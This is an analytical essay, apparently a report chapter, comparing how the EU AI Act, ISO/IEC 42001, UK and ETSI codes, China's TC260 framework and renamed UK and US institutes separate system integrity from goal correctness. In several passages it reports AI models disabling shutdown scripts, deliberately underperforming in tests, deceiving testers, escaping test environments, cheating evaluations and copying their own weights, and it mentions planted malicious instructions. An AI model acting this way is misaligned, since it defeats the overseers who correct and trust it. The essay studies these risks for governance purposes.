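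The transitional rules may discourage a provider from correcting a bad goal. If the recruitment company lawfully sells one copy of its tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant design change brings in all the duties at once. Replacing the training target would probably count as one, so the company can avoid the extra work by leaving the tool as it is. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design is unchanged. EU equality law continues to apply to the chain, but a rejected applicant would have to suspect discrimination and bring a claim.

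Technical standards will determine much of what the high-risk articles mean in practice. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, meaning one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, and the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

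The other standards are still in development. The Commission's request covers risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment, as well as quality management. This list fits the label *lists together*. It has no separate item on choosing a system's objective, so any guidance on that must come under risk management or data. If the data standard requires only that a provider write down its assumptions, the recruitment company could write down a false one and still benefit from the presumption.

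Outsiders have had difficulty following this work. In late November, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness about how the standards bodies develop these texts (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Alignment in the rules for general-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. Under Article 3, this risk comes from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and its effects can spread widely through the economy or society. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than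 $10^{25}$ computing operations. A model trained with less computation falls outside the stricter rules unless the Commission designates it, even if it has a bad goal and affects many people.

Recital 110 describes the risks lawmakers had in mind, which include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This wording is unusually direct for a law, but human intent is narrower than goal correctness. If a company meant its chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible, a chatbot that did so would match the company's intent even if that goal was wrong. Recitals also guide interpretation of the Act but do not themselves create duties.

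Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Cybersecurity alone therefore does not satisfy the article. But the article does not mention objectives or alignment, and a provider might concentrate its evaluations on dangerous abilities, such as help with making weapons. The recital and the article together list the two properties without explaining how they are related.

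### Loss of control and stolen weights in the code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and completed in July 2025, provides much of this detail. The Code is voluntary, but providers of models with systemic risk must comply with Article 55 whether or not they sign it. The relevant chapter is Safety and Security.

The chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The chapter's list of possible causes includes misalignment with human intent or values, deception, and resistance to having goals changed. All three could arise without anyone tampering with the model's weights.

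The code of practice also distinguishes a model's capabilities from its "propensities", or tendencies. A model may be capable of deceiving its users without tending to do so. Signatories should consider propensities such as misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, and discriminatory bias.

One commitment requires signatories to protect model weights against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. A separate commitment on safety covers measures such as filtering training data and training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The provisions on insiders link the two subjects because they address the possibility that a model might copy its own weights out of the company, in which case a fault in the model's goals would become a security problem.

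The code requires some evidence about objectives as well as a process for assessing them. When a signatory releases a model, it must give the EU's AI Office a report with its evaluation results, its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable, and an explanation of how it intends the model to behave. The AI Office can therefore compare the written goal with evidence of what the model tends to do. A provider that sent only proof of encrypted weights and complete logs would not meet these requirements, so the chapter gets the label *separates*.

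This evidence is limited because the signatory sets its own thresholds for acceptable risk. It must define them by capability, but including propensities is optional. It could therefore argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever it tends to do. That argument is sensible for a weak model, but it doesn't address the model's goals, and it becomes less convincing as models improve. Seth and Sankarapu's point about concealed objectives still applies to stronger models.

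The code may also miss ordinary bad goals because it is concerned with systemic risk. If another ChatGPT update flattered its users, the chapter would require OpenAI to assess the problem only if the company first treated the flattery as a possible systemic risk, perhaps to public health. Signatories also do not have to show that the behaviour they intend is what users and other affected people have good reason to want. If a company deliberately designed a flattering chatbot and described it accurately, the evidence would match the written goal.

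Some of the commitments are purely about process. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one that requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company has to promote a healthy risk culture. Such rules could have helped the OpenAI testers who had doubts in April 2025, because someone responsible for assurance might have pressed their concerns. That person would still have needed a reason to count flattery as a risk.

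The code also carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. Providers may rely on it to show compliance, but it gives them no presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. The Commission does not have to accept a provider's own evidence. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It could use that power to test what a model tends to do, including tendencies that the provider left out of its report.

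## What certificates, audit logs and attestation prove

Buyers of an AI system can rarely inspect its goal, so they rely on evidence from the supplier, such as a management certificate, an audit log or a signed report from the hardware that runs the model. Each of these proves something specific, but a system with a bad objective can come with all of them. People who sell or promote such evidence sometimes overstate what it proves.

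### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation manages its AI work. An organisation can get a certificate showing that it meets these requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical Indian edition.

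Top management must adopt an AI policy, and the organisation then chooses objectives consistent with it. The definitions specify that AI objectives "are set by the organization". The organisation must document and monitor its objectives, make them measurable if practicable, and take account of applicable requirements. It must also identify the people its AI affects and what they require, but it decides which of those requirements the management system will address.

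An AI objective in this sense is a target for the organisation, such as cutting the cost of handling complaints by 10%. Choosing what a particular model learns to predict is a lower-level engineering decision. An annex lists controls for documenting a system's requirements and design and for defining how to validate the result. The organisation can leave out a control if it justifies doing so.

The standard's best protection against a bad goal is its compulsory impact assessment. The organisation has to assess how a system's use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. Even a supplier with flawless security would have to do this, so the standard treats integrity and goals separately. But the assessment has no pass mark. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and its own managers approve whatever risk remains.

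### What the auditor samples

An outside certification body awards the certificate. The rules for these bodies are in ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), a final draft of the standard that ISO (2025) published that July. These rules tie audit length to the number of people who work on the client's AI and provide for sampling when a client has several sites.

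Auditors can't read every file, so they pick some records and interview some staff. Suppose a firm runs 40 AI systems, one of which has a badly chosen goal, and the auditor picks the files of five systems at random. The chance that the bad system is among them is 12.5%. Even if it is, the auditor mainly checks whether the firm followed its process, for example whether it assessed the system's impacts and whether the right manager accepted the risk.

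A good auditor might notice more, because the rules require audit teams to know about AI and the client's line of business. But to stay impartial, certifiers may not recommend specific solutions for a client's AI systems. They can point out opportunities for improvement, which the client is free to ignore.

The draft rules also limit what a certificate can stand for. A company that wants to put a mark of conformity on an AI product needs a separate product scheme. Certifiers must have insurance or other cover for claims, but according to a note, this cover is for failures to meet organisational obligations, not for product liability.

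Two firms with opposite objectives can therefore both earn the certificate. Suppose each offers a chatbot for people in debt. One firm wants its users out of debt after as few conversations as possible. The other sells advertising and wants users to spend at least 30 minutes a day with the chatbot. Each objective is measurable, fits the firm's policy and appears in a monthly report. The second firm records in its impact assessment that some users may come to depend on the chatbot, rates the risk as acceptable, and has a manager approve it. Unless a law forbids the practice, an auditor would have little reason to refuse the certificate. The auditor could more easily object if the firm had left dependence out of the assessment, because the standard requires firms to look for such effects.

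ISO claims more than this on its product page for *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), where it lists among the benefits that the standard "ensures ethical and responsible use of artificial intelligence". ISO also explains there that the standard is for managing AI across an organisation, rather than for looking at "the details of specific AI applications". It is hard to see how anyone could ensure that an application is ethical without looking at its details.

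*ISO 42001 Clause 6.2 AI Objectives and Planning to Achieve Them*, a guide on iso-docs.com, says the clause makes AI projects "not only effective but also ethically sound". It also says the clause covers staff competence and training, which the standard deals with elsewhere. The standard's introduction makes the more modest claim that a conforming organisation "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability".

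### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The British government's security code concentrates on integrity. The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), sets out 13 voluntary principles for protecting AI systems, from staff training to the secure deletion of old models. Some people who responded to the consultation wanted the government to make the code compulsory. According to the *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), DSIT chose instead to turn it into a global standard, and took the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI).

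The wording of ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is nearly the same as that of the British government's code. ETSI issued it as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted a later version as a full European Standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. The British government has committed to updating its code to match.

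ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of files) so that customers can check that model components are authentic. It also says developers should keep a log of changes to system prompts. OpenAI's late-night change to ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025 would belong in such a log.

ETSI defines an AI system as one that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives", and it takes those objectives as given. Before building a system, an organisation must document the business requirement or problem it wants to address. The invented hospital could comply by writing "our average wait is too long". Operators should analyse their logs to ensure that a model continues to produce "desired outputs", but ETSI doesn't specify who decides which outputs are desired. Neither the code nor the standard addresses whether a goal is right, which is reasonable for documents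 about security.

DSIT's 2024 consultation document, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, limits the department's work to cyber risks to AI, "rather than wider issues relating to AI, such as safety". Neither the final standard nor the main text of the code has such an explicit disclaimer, though both come close by defining AI security as a subset of cyber security.

In the same document, the department calls cyber security "an essential precondition for the safety of AI systems". Under this description, a secure system can still be unsafe. The department then commissioned a security architect, John Sotiropoulos, to explain how to follow the code. His *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* makes a stronger claim: "AI Security underpins all aspects of AI Safety and safeguards Responsible AI".

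Sotiropoulos adds that poor security practices often cause or worsen problems such as bias. This is true when someone poisons the training data, but the hospital algorithm was biased because it was built to predict spending, and better security would not have changed that.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A *tamper-evident log* lets an outsider detect changes to past records. It relies on a *cryptographic hash*, which anyone can compute from a file. Changing a single character produces a different hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody has a practical way to make another file with the same hash.

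Suppose that the hospital's booking system records three decisions, $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$. The software computes a chain of hashes:

$$h_1 = H(e_1), \quad h_2 = H(h_1, e_2), \quad h_3 = H(h_2, e_3).$$

Each hash depends on the one before it. If someone later edits $e_1$, then $h_1$ changes, and so do $h_2$ and $h_3$.

A person who controlled the whole log could make the edit and recompute the chain. To make this detectable, the hospital signs the latest hash every midnight and sends it to an outside auditor. A *digital signature* requires a private key that only the signer holds, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The auditor later recomputes the chain from the first entry and compares the result with the signed hash. If they match, nobody has changed, removed or reordered those entries since that midnight.

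The hash protects entries only after it is sent off-site, so a clerk could alter a morning entry that afternoon, before the hash is sent, without being detected. The auditor also cannot tell from the hashes whether the software recorded every decision, or whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. A hash chain would make the logs that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems harder to falsify, but an accurate log does not mean that the system ranked patients well.

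### How hardware attestation works

Attestation applies hashes and signatures to a running system, and is most useful when the system runs on somebody else's computers. For example, the hospital might rent a server from a cloud company and want to confirm that the server is running the approved booking model before sending it any referral letters.

1. The hospital's testers compute a hash of the approved package, including the software, settings and weights. This is the *reference value*.
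2. When the server starts, a protected part of its processor computes a hash of what it is loading. In many designs it hashes a small loading program, which then hashes the weights.
3. The hospital sends the server a random number. The processor signs this number together with the hash, using a private key protected inside the chip. The random number prevents the cloud company from sending an old report again.
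4. The hospital checks the signature with a public key that the chip's manufacturer has certified, which shows that a genuine processor produced the report.
5. The hospital compares the reported hash with the reference value.
6. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the hospital accepts the server and sends the letters. Otherwise it refuses.

With $m$ for the reported hash and $m_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference value, the verdict is

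$$\text{accept if the signature is valid and } m = m_{\text{ref}}.$$

This rule doesn't cover what the model does with a referral letter. The verdict also depends on the manufacturer's keys staying secret and the chip having no exploitable flaw. It covers only what was hashed, so it may not cover documents the model looks up later.

### A bad objective that passes every step

Suppose the approved objective is still "shortest average wait". Three patients need a specialist team that can treat only one at a time. Their treatments take one, two and six days, and the urgent patient needs the six-day treatment.

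The model books the shortest treatment first, so the patients wait 0, 1 and 3 days, an average of 1.3. If the team treated the urgent patient first, the waits would be 0, 6 and 7 days, an average of 4.3. The model therefore does very well on its target, but the urgent patient is last, and every new referral for a quick treatment pushes her further back.

| Evidence | What the checker asks | Result |
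|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Did the hospital document its objective, assess the impacts and approve the remaining risk? | Yes. The file notes that complex cases may wait longer. |
| Signature | Did a genuine processor sign a fresh report? | Yes |
| Model hash | Does it match the reference value? | Yes |
| Log | Does the chain match the auditor's signed copy? | Yes |
| Verdict | Is this the approved system, with unaltered records? | Yes |

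All five answers are correct. Finding the fault would require comparing the order of the patients with their medical need, which none of the checks does. The note about complex cases in the hospital's impact assessment is the nearest thing to a warning, and a manager has already approved it.

### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

Attestation is still valuable because testers examine one copy of a model and patients depend on another. If the two copies' hashes match, the test results apply to the copy in use. Without that proof, a supplier could submit one model for testing and deploy a cheaper one, or deploy the tested model and quietly replace it later.

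Some invented numbers show how much this can be worth. Suppose that testing makes the hospital 90% confident that a model ranks patients by urgency, and that it would have only 50% confidence in an untested replacement. If there is an 80% chance that the deployed model is the tested one, the hospital's overall confidence is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82.$$

A successful attestation raises this to almost 0.90, but no further, because the remaining doubt is about the test. If the hospital tested only for average waiting time, the attestation proves only that the deployed model is the one that did well on that measure.

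*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a research and policy agenda, calls for standards that extend this kind of proof back to training. It proposes attestation that gives "end-to-end provable integrity" without noticeably slowing the work. The attested record could include the training target, so a health system deciding whether to buy the high-risk care algorithm could have confirmed that its developers trained it to predict spending. The buyer would still have needed to see why spending was a poor target. Finding out what a model has learned takes a different kind of audit, one that examines the model's objectives directly.

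### Whether security standards should cover task alignment

Gekker and colleagues also want security standards to cover more than integrity. They argue that as AI systems become more agentic, these standards should address "task alignment", limits on what an agent may execute, and rules for how agents communicate, and should cover accidental harm as well as attacks. More than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society contributed to their agenda, and ranked AI security standards seventh among its priorities for cost-effectiveness.

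"Task alignment" most naturally means that an agent does the task its user gave it. There are good reasons to make this part of security. If a booking agent cancels 200 appointments, the hospital suffers the same loss whether an attacker hid an instruction in a referral letter or the agent misunderstood its task. Narrow permissions, monitoring and a way to undo the agent's actions would limit the damage in both cases. Gekker and colleagues argue that unless security includes task alignment, organisations have no common basis for deciding what "secure" means for an agent. Buyers also often ask for security certificates, so a test of task alignment inside a security standard could reach suppliers who would never commission one separately.

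The agenda itself contains some of the best arguments against the idea. It calls for requirements that auditors can measure and rejects vague ones, such as "adequately protect" model weights. It notes that people use "alignment" inconsistently, sometimes for alignment with one user and sometimes for alignment with society's values. It also warns against standardising terms too early. It suggests starting new standards from a grid of security objectives, such as isolation, supervision and attestation, and components, such as hardware, models and data. The suggested objectives do not include task alignment.

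Some contributors disclose that they could also profit from broader standards. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies. Another co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for detecting misalignment in agents. RAND, the research organisation where several others work, had the paper reviewed by people with no financial interest in its recommendations. These interests are a reason to ask exactly what a supplier would have to test, though they don't make the proposal wrong.

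A test of task alignment would still not establish that an agent's goal is correct. An agent told to minimise patients' average wait would pass by booking the quick cases first, and a security auditor might not know enough medicine to question the instruction.

Including task alignment in a standard still seems worthwhile where testers can measure it, for instance by checking whether an agent keeps to its task when a letter contains misleading text. The main danger is that a combined score could hide failures on task alignment. Suppose a standard has 100 checks, 96 on integrity and four on task alignment. A supplier that failed only those four would score 96%, and a buyer who saw only the total might think the agent was almost perfect on both. The standard could prevent this by giving the four checks their own pass mark and requiring suppliers to publish the result separately.

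## China's AI safety framework and the renamed British and American institutes

English has separate words for safety and security, so people can argue over whether a security standard should cover alignment. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both. If a supplier called the invented hospital's booking system *anquan*, a Chinese reader could take this to mean that nobody can tamper with it, or that it won't harm patients. One could reasonably expect people drafting in Chinese to mistake an intact system for one with a correct goal more often than people drafting in English do.

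China's AI Safety Governance Framework gives little support to that expectation. The 2026 version distinguishes attacks from a model's own misbehaviour more clearly than the 2024 version did, but it still uses the same word for both. Britain and the United States kept separate words for the two but removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. The British institute has since put millions of pounds into alignment research.

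### How translators render *anquan*

The framework comes from a standards committee, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI, guides the project. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator keeps its influence over AI policy partly through TC260's annual updates. TC260 has released each version in September, during a national cybersecurity week.

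None of the versions is binding, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls the latest one a benchmark that regulators may follow. Work on standards has also followed quickly. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that TC260 took four months to draft a plan of the standards needed to implement the first version. Ten days after the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

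Translators render the framework's title differently. TC260 uses "Safety" in English, while the law firm Haynes Boone titled its summary *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) uses "Safety" for the framework's title but describes the opening chapter as general principles of AI "security". The official English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) also uses both words, including in a single sentence about responding rapidly to "AI safety hazards" and "AI security threats".

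The translation of *anquan* can affect how a reader judges the document. Version 1.0 tells developers to adopt "secure development standards" to remove security flaws and discriminatory tendencies from their models. In English, this looks like using a security measure to fix unfairness. "Secure" presumably translates *anquan* here, so the original could equally mean "safe development standards", which would be a vague remedy but not a confused one.

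Chinese writers can specify which kind of *anquan* they mean by adding a second word. *Wangluo anquan* is network security, *shuju anquan* is data security, and *anquan duiqi* is safety alignment. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, contrasts AI *anquan* with network and data *anquan* in its AI governance report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). The report finds that AI risks take more varied forms and are harder to test for, and that defences are still experimental.

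Hu Naying, who works on AI safety governance at the same institute, separates the two problems more clearly than most English-language guidance does. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), a commentary on AI systems that overstep their limits, Hu describes an imbalance between a model's task goals and its safety constraints. If developers reward completed tasks and give too little attention to how the model completes them, it may exploit loopholes and only appear to succeed. Hu treats weak outside protection as a separate fault, noting that writing "no internet access" in a prompt does not disconnect a model from the network. For the first problem, Hu recommends alignment training that covers a model's actions as well as its answers, and for the second, network isolation and minimal permissions.

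### Loss of control in the three versions

The table shows where TC260 put loss of control in each version, and the response it described.

| Version | Classes of risk | Place of loss of control | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Inherent in the technology; arising from its use | Last item under "ethical risks" | Emergency controls in key sectors |
| 2.0 (2025) | Adds "derivative" risks to society, such as job losses | A governing principle, and first in an appendix on trustworthy AI | Human final say, "circuit breakers" and one-click control |
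| 3.0 (2026) | Keeps the three classes, with new detail on agents and robots | A governing principle, with specific behaviours listed under model risks | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

Version 1.0 describes a future AI that gathers outside resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from people. A summary table at the end pairs each risk with technical countermeasures, and for this one it lists only the emergency controls. These controls can stop an intact system too, so they are not integrity measures. Like the OECD's override mechanisms, they help only once someone has noticed a problem, and at the hospital, booking the quick cases first could look like normal operation for years.

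Alignment appears separately, in advice that developers assess their models for bias and produce "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" to keep ethical and value risks controllable. The same list includes encryption, secure training environments and the ability to return to an earlier version of a product. TC260 does not explain how these measures relate, or how a developer would show that an alignment algorithm works. Version 1.0 therefore gets the label *lists together*. Its summary table comes closest to substitution where it lists "secure development" as the only measure against bias in models, but the advice to assess bias partly makes up for this.

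Version 1.0's most useful advice for avoiding a wrong goal is that developers should follow ethical principles from the requirements stage onwards, for example by holding ethical reviews, listening to public opinion and talking to the people they expect to use the product. If the hospital's supplier had spoken to seriously ill patients at that stage, it might never have chosen "shortest average wait" as the goal.

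Version 2.0 made human control much more prominent. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, quoted in China Daily (2025), called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance. TC260 also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). The grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates, but not on its goals.

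Human control also differs from goal correctness. The hospital's managers fully control a system that minimises average waits, and they could keep it running because they like the figures. Sheehan and Singer note that AI escaping human control would also escape the Communist Party's control, which is one reason for Beijing's interest. Control keeps a system answerable to whoever holds it, but the people the system affects may want something else. According to published accounts, version 2.0 also lists its protections against attack and against loss of control together.

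### What changed in September 2026

According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 and kept the plan of classifying risks and then matching them with technical and administrative measures. The change most relevant to goals is in the chapter on risks.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists attacks on a model separately from misbehaviour by the model. The entry on attacks covers malicious instructions, altered weights and planted backdoors. The entry on behaviour that departs from expectations covers a model that breaks rules to finish its task, takes permissions or resources without authorisation, deceives its testers or refuses its user's instructions, all of which can happen without an intruder. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did badly in tests, or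 broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores.

Another entry says that weak alignment during training can leave a model with a poor understanding of its safety rules. TC260 adds that outsiders find it hard to audit a closed model's safety mechanisms, and that anyone with an open model may be able to remove its safeguards.

Version 1.0 of the framework put unsuitable content and deliberate data poisoning in the same entry. Version 3.0 has one entry for false or biased training data that harms a model's "value alignment" and another for data poisoned by an attacker. The EU AI Act's poisoning rules make a similar distinction.

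The framework's entry on algorithmic bias goes further, stating that developers' preferences or poor data can make an algorithm's *design purpose* unfair, as well as its decisions and outputs. The hospital algorithm that predicted spending fits this description. Few governance documents acknowledge that an algorithm's purpose may be at fault.

The separation between system integrity and goal correctness is incomplete. An entry on how AI agents plan lists design limits, changes in the environment and malicious interference as joint causes of misunderstood intentions and hijacked goals. An engineer would need to know which cause was responsible before choosing a remedy.

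The risk chapter of version 3.0 gets the label *lists together*. It distinguishes wrong goals from attacks better than version 1.0 did, but it is a list of risks and does not require anyone to provide evidence. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the state broadcaster CNR, mentions accompanying measures on testing, traceability, company responsibility and emergency handling. Companies are to assess themselves, with third parties verifying the results and regulators making spot checks. If the tests cover objectives, this could produce good evidence about them. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre under the Cyberspace Administration, told CNR that China still needs routine professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of guardrails. The first two concern integrity, and guardrails do not correct a system's goals.

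The term "value alignment" also does not specify whose values count. Sheehan and Singer say the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far has been control of politically sensitive content. A chatbot could follow the state's content rules closely and still flatter a distressed user or give poor medical advice. A Chinese regulator's finding that a model is aligned may therefore be weak evidence that it serves its users well.

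The framework's history suggests that vocabulary is a minor cause of confusion. The distinction became sharper from 2024 to 2026 while the word and the committee stayed the same, so neither can explain the change. The incidents that TC260 cites are a more likely reason. Drafters in the United Arab Emirates had both English words available and still put encryption, fallback plans and impartial decisions under one heading.

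### The British institute after its renaming

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. His department said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It added that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change.

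Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, objected that the government had removed bias from the institute's scope. This is a serious loss for anyone worried about systems with wrong goals, because the hospital algorithm's fault came to light as racial bias. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, sees the renaming as an open acknowledgement of a shift towards national security and crime.

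Alignment fared much better than bias. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million international fund for research into keeping advanced AI systems acting as people intend. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to about 60 projects in eight countries. By comparison, the institute's main grant scheme before the renaming, which funded research on society's resilience to AI, was worth £8.5 million. Some of the new money comes from companies whose models the researchers may criticise, which could affect the projects' independence.

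Some of the institute's own research concerns evidence about goals. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025), by Buhl and colleagues, sets out how a developer might argue that an AI system doing research inside the company would not sabotage it. Developers would train the system through debates in which copies of the model point out flaws in each other's answers. They would then have to support four claims:

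1. The system has become good at the debate game.
2. Good play means that it is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest in use.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

A signed model file would not by itself support any of these claims, though it could help with the third by showing that nobody had replaced the system after training. The second claim is the hardest to establish, because a model might win debates by being persuasive. The institute was working on this problem after it dropped "safety" from its name.

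### The American institute after its renaming

The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that the new centre would support innovation. Its announced tasks included making voluntary agreements with AI companies, testing for "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and checking foreign systems for backdoors. The announcement did not list alignment among these tasks or offer grants for alignment research.

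In March 2025, before the American institute was renamed, *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's outside partners, and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

CAISI has nevertheless studied behaviour as well as security. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On security, it found that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model tested were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the US models did, which is evidence about the models' biases. CAISI researchers later described agents that cheated on evaluations, for example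 by looking up solutions online, which is a form of specification gaming.

Both governments dropped "safety" from their institute's name, but only the British one launched a large alignment fund. The new names reflected political priorities but did not accurately predict what would happen to work on goal correctness in either country. The task lists and budgets were more informative.

### When developers offer alignment as safety

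Researchers also disagree about what the English words should mean. Lin and colleagues separate accidents from attacks and classify a misaligned objective as a safety problem. They trace the confusion partly to the history of the term "AI safety", which grew out of concern about future superintelligent systems and which some people later stretched to cover almost any harm from AI. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, for instance, includes malicious use.

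The best argument for Lin and colleagues' division is that attackers, unlike accidents, adapt to defences. Suppose one referral letter in 10,000 contains a phrase that sends its patient to the front of the queue. A hospital that receives 500 letters a week would see this about once every 20 weeks, but an attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in every letter. A 99.99% success rate on ordinary letters therefore suggests that accidents will be rare, but it is almost no evidence that the system can resist an attack. Lin and colleagues argue that clear terms would help funders and regulators direct money and rules at the right kind of threat.

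Some safety engineers have a different complaint, that AI developers present alignment as if it were safety. In 2023, Khlaaf objected to the idea that a system is safe if it meets its developer's intent. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established safety methods and terms with poorly defined alternatives.

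Singhal, a computer scientist, develops the complaint in detail. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and what counts as tolerable depends on current social values. Safety engineers also treat safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who use it. Computer security applies a narrower test, in which the owner's policy divides a system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and security mechanisms keep the system out of the unauthorised ones.

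Singhal then applies both definitions to the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. In each, the developer writes the principles that guide the model, sets the danger thresholds and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. By these definitions, the frameworks are closer to security than to safety, even when they address a model's own goals. A company could fully comply with its framework while the wider system remained dangerous. Singhal uses the term "conscience fallacy" for the mistaken belief that a system is safe because its makers have installed a conscience in its most visible part.

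For example, a clinic might dismiss the nurses who used to catch mistakes and use a well-aligned chatbot to decide which callers need an ambulance. The chatbot is honest, does what patients would want and makes few errors, but some of those errors now kill people because nobody is there to notice them. Better alignment might reduce the number of errors, but the clinic would still have no way to catch the rest.

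Singhal's argument classifies too much as security. It treats a test of whether a model deceives its developer as a security test because the developer set the limit that the model must not cross. Yet such a test gives evidence about the model's goals, which a signed file cannot. Social tolerance is also a difficult standard to apply, since no society has specified how often a chatbot may fail to recommend an ambulance when someone needs one. Singhal acknowledges that the contrast between safety and security is analytical and that security measures can make people safer.

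The table applies each set of definitions to four cases.

| Case | Lin and colleagues | Singhal | Integrity and goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | Security | Security | Confidentiality fails; the goal is unaffected |
| The hospital algorithm predicts spending instead of illness | Safety | Safety | Intact system, wrong goal |
| A model disables its shutdown script to finish a task | Safety, because there is no attacker | Security, because the model crosses its developer's line | Unauthorised change, made by a model pursuing its task in an unwanted way |
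| The clinic dismisses its nurses | Safety | Safety, even if the model stays within every limit | Both may hold |

The shutdown case shows that counts of "safety failures" and "security failures" can mislead, because two researchers could reasonably classify the same incident differently. The clinic case matters more for judging governance documents, because it shows that a system can be intact and have a good goal but still be unsafe.

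A document labelled *separates* may therefore still fall short on safety. The EU's code of practice has that label, but Singhal's objection would apply because signatories set their own limits on acceptable risk. To meet the objection, drafters would have to let someone other than the developer set those limits, and require evidence from the settings where people use the model.

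## The 2026 guidance on AI agents from six cybersecurity agencies

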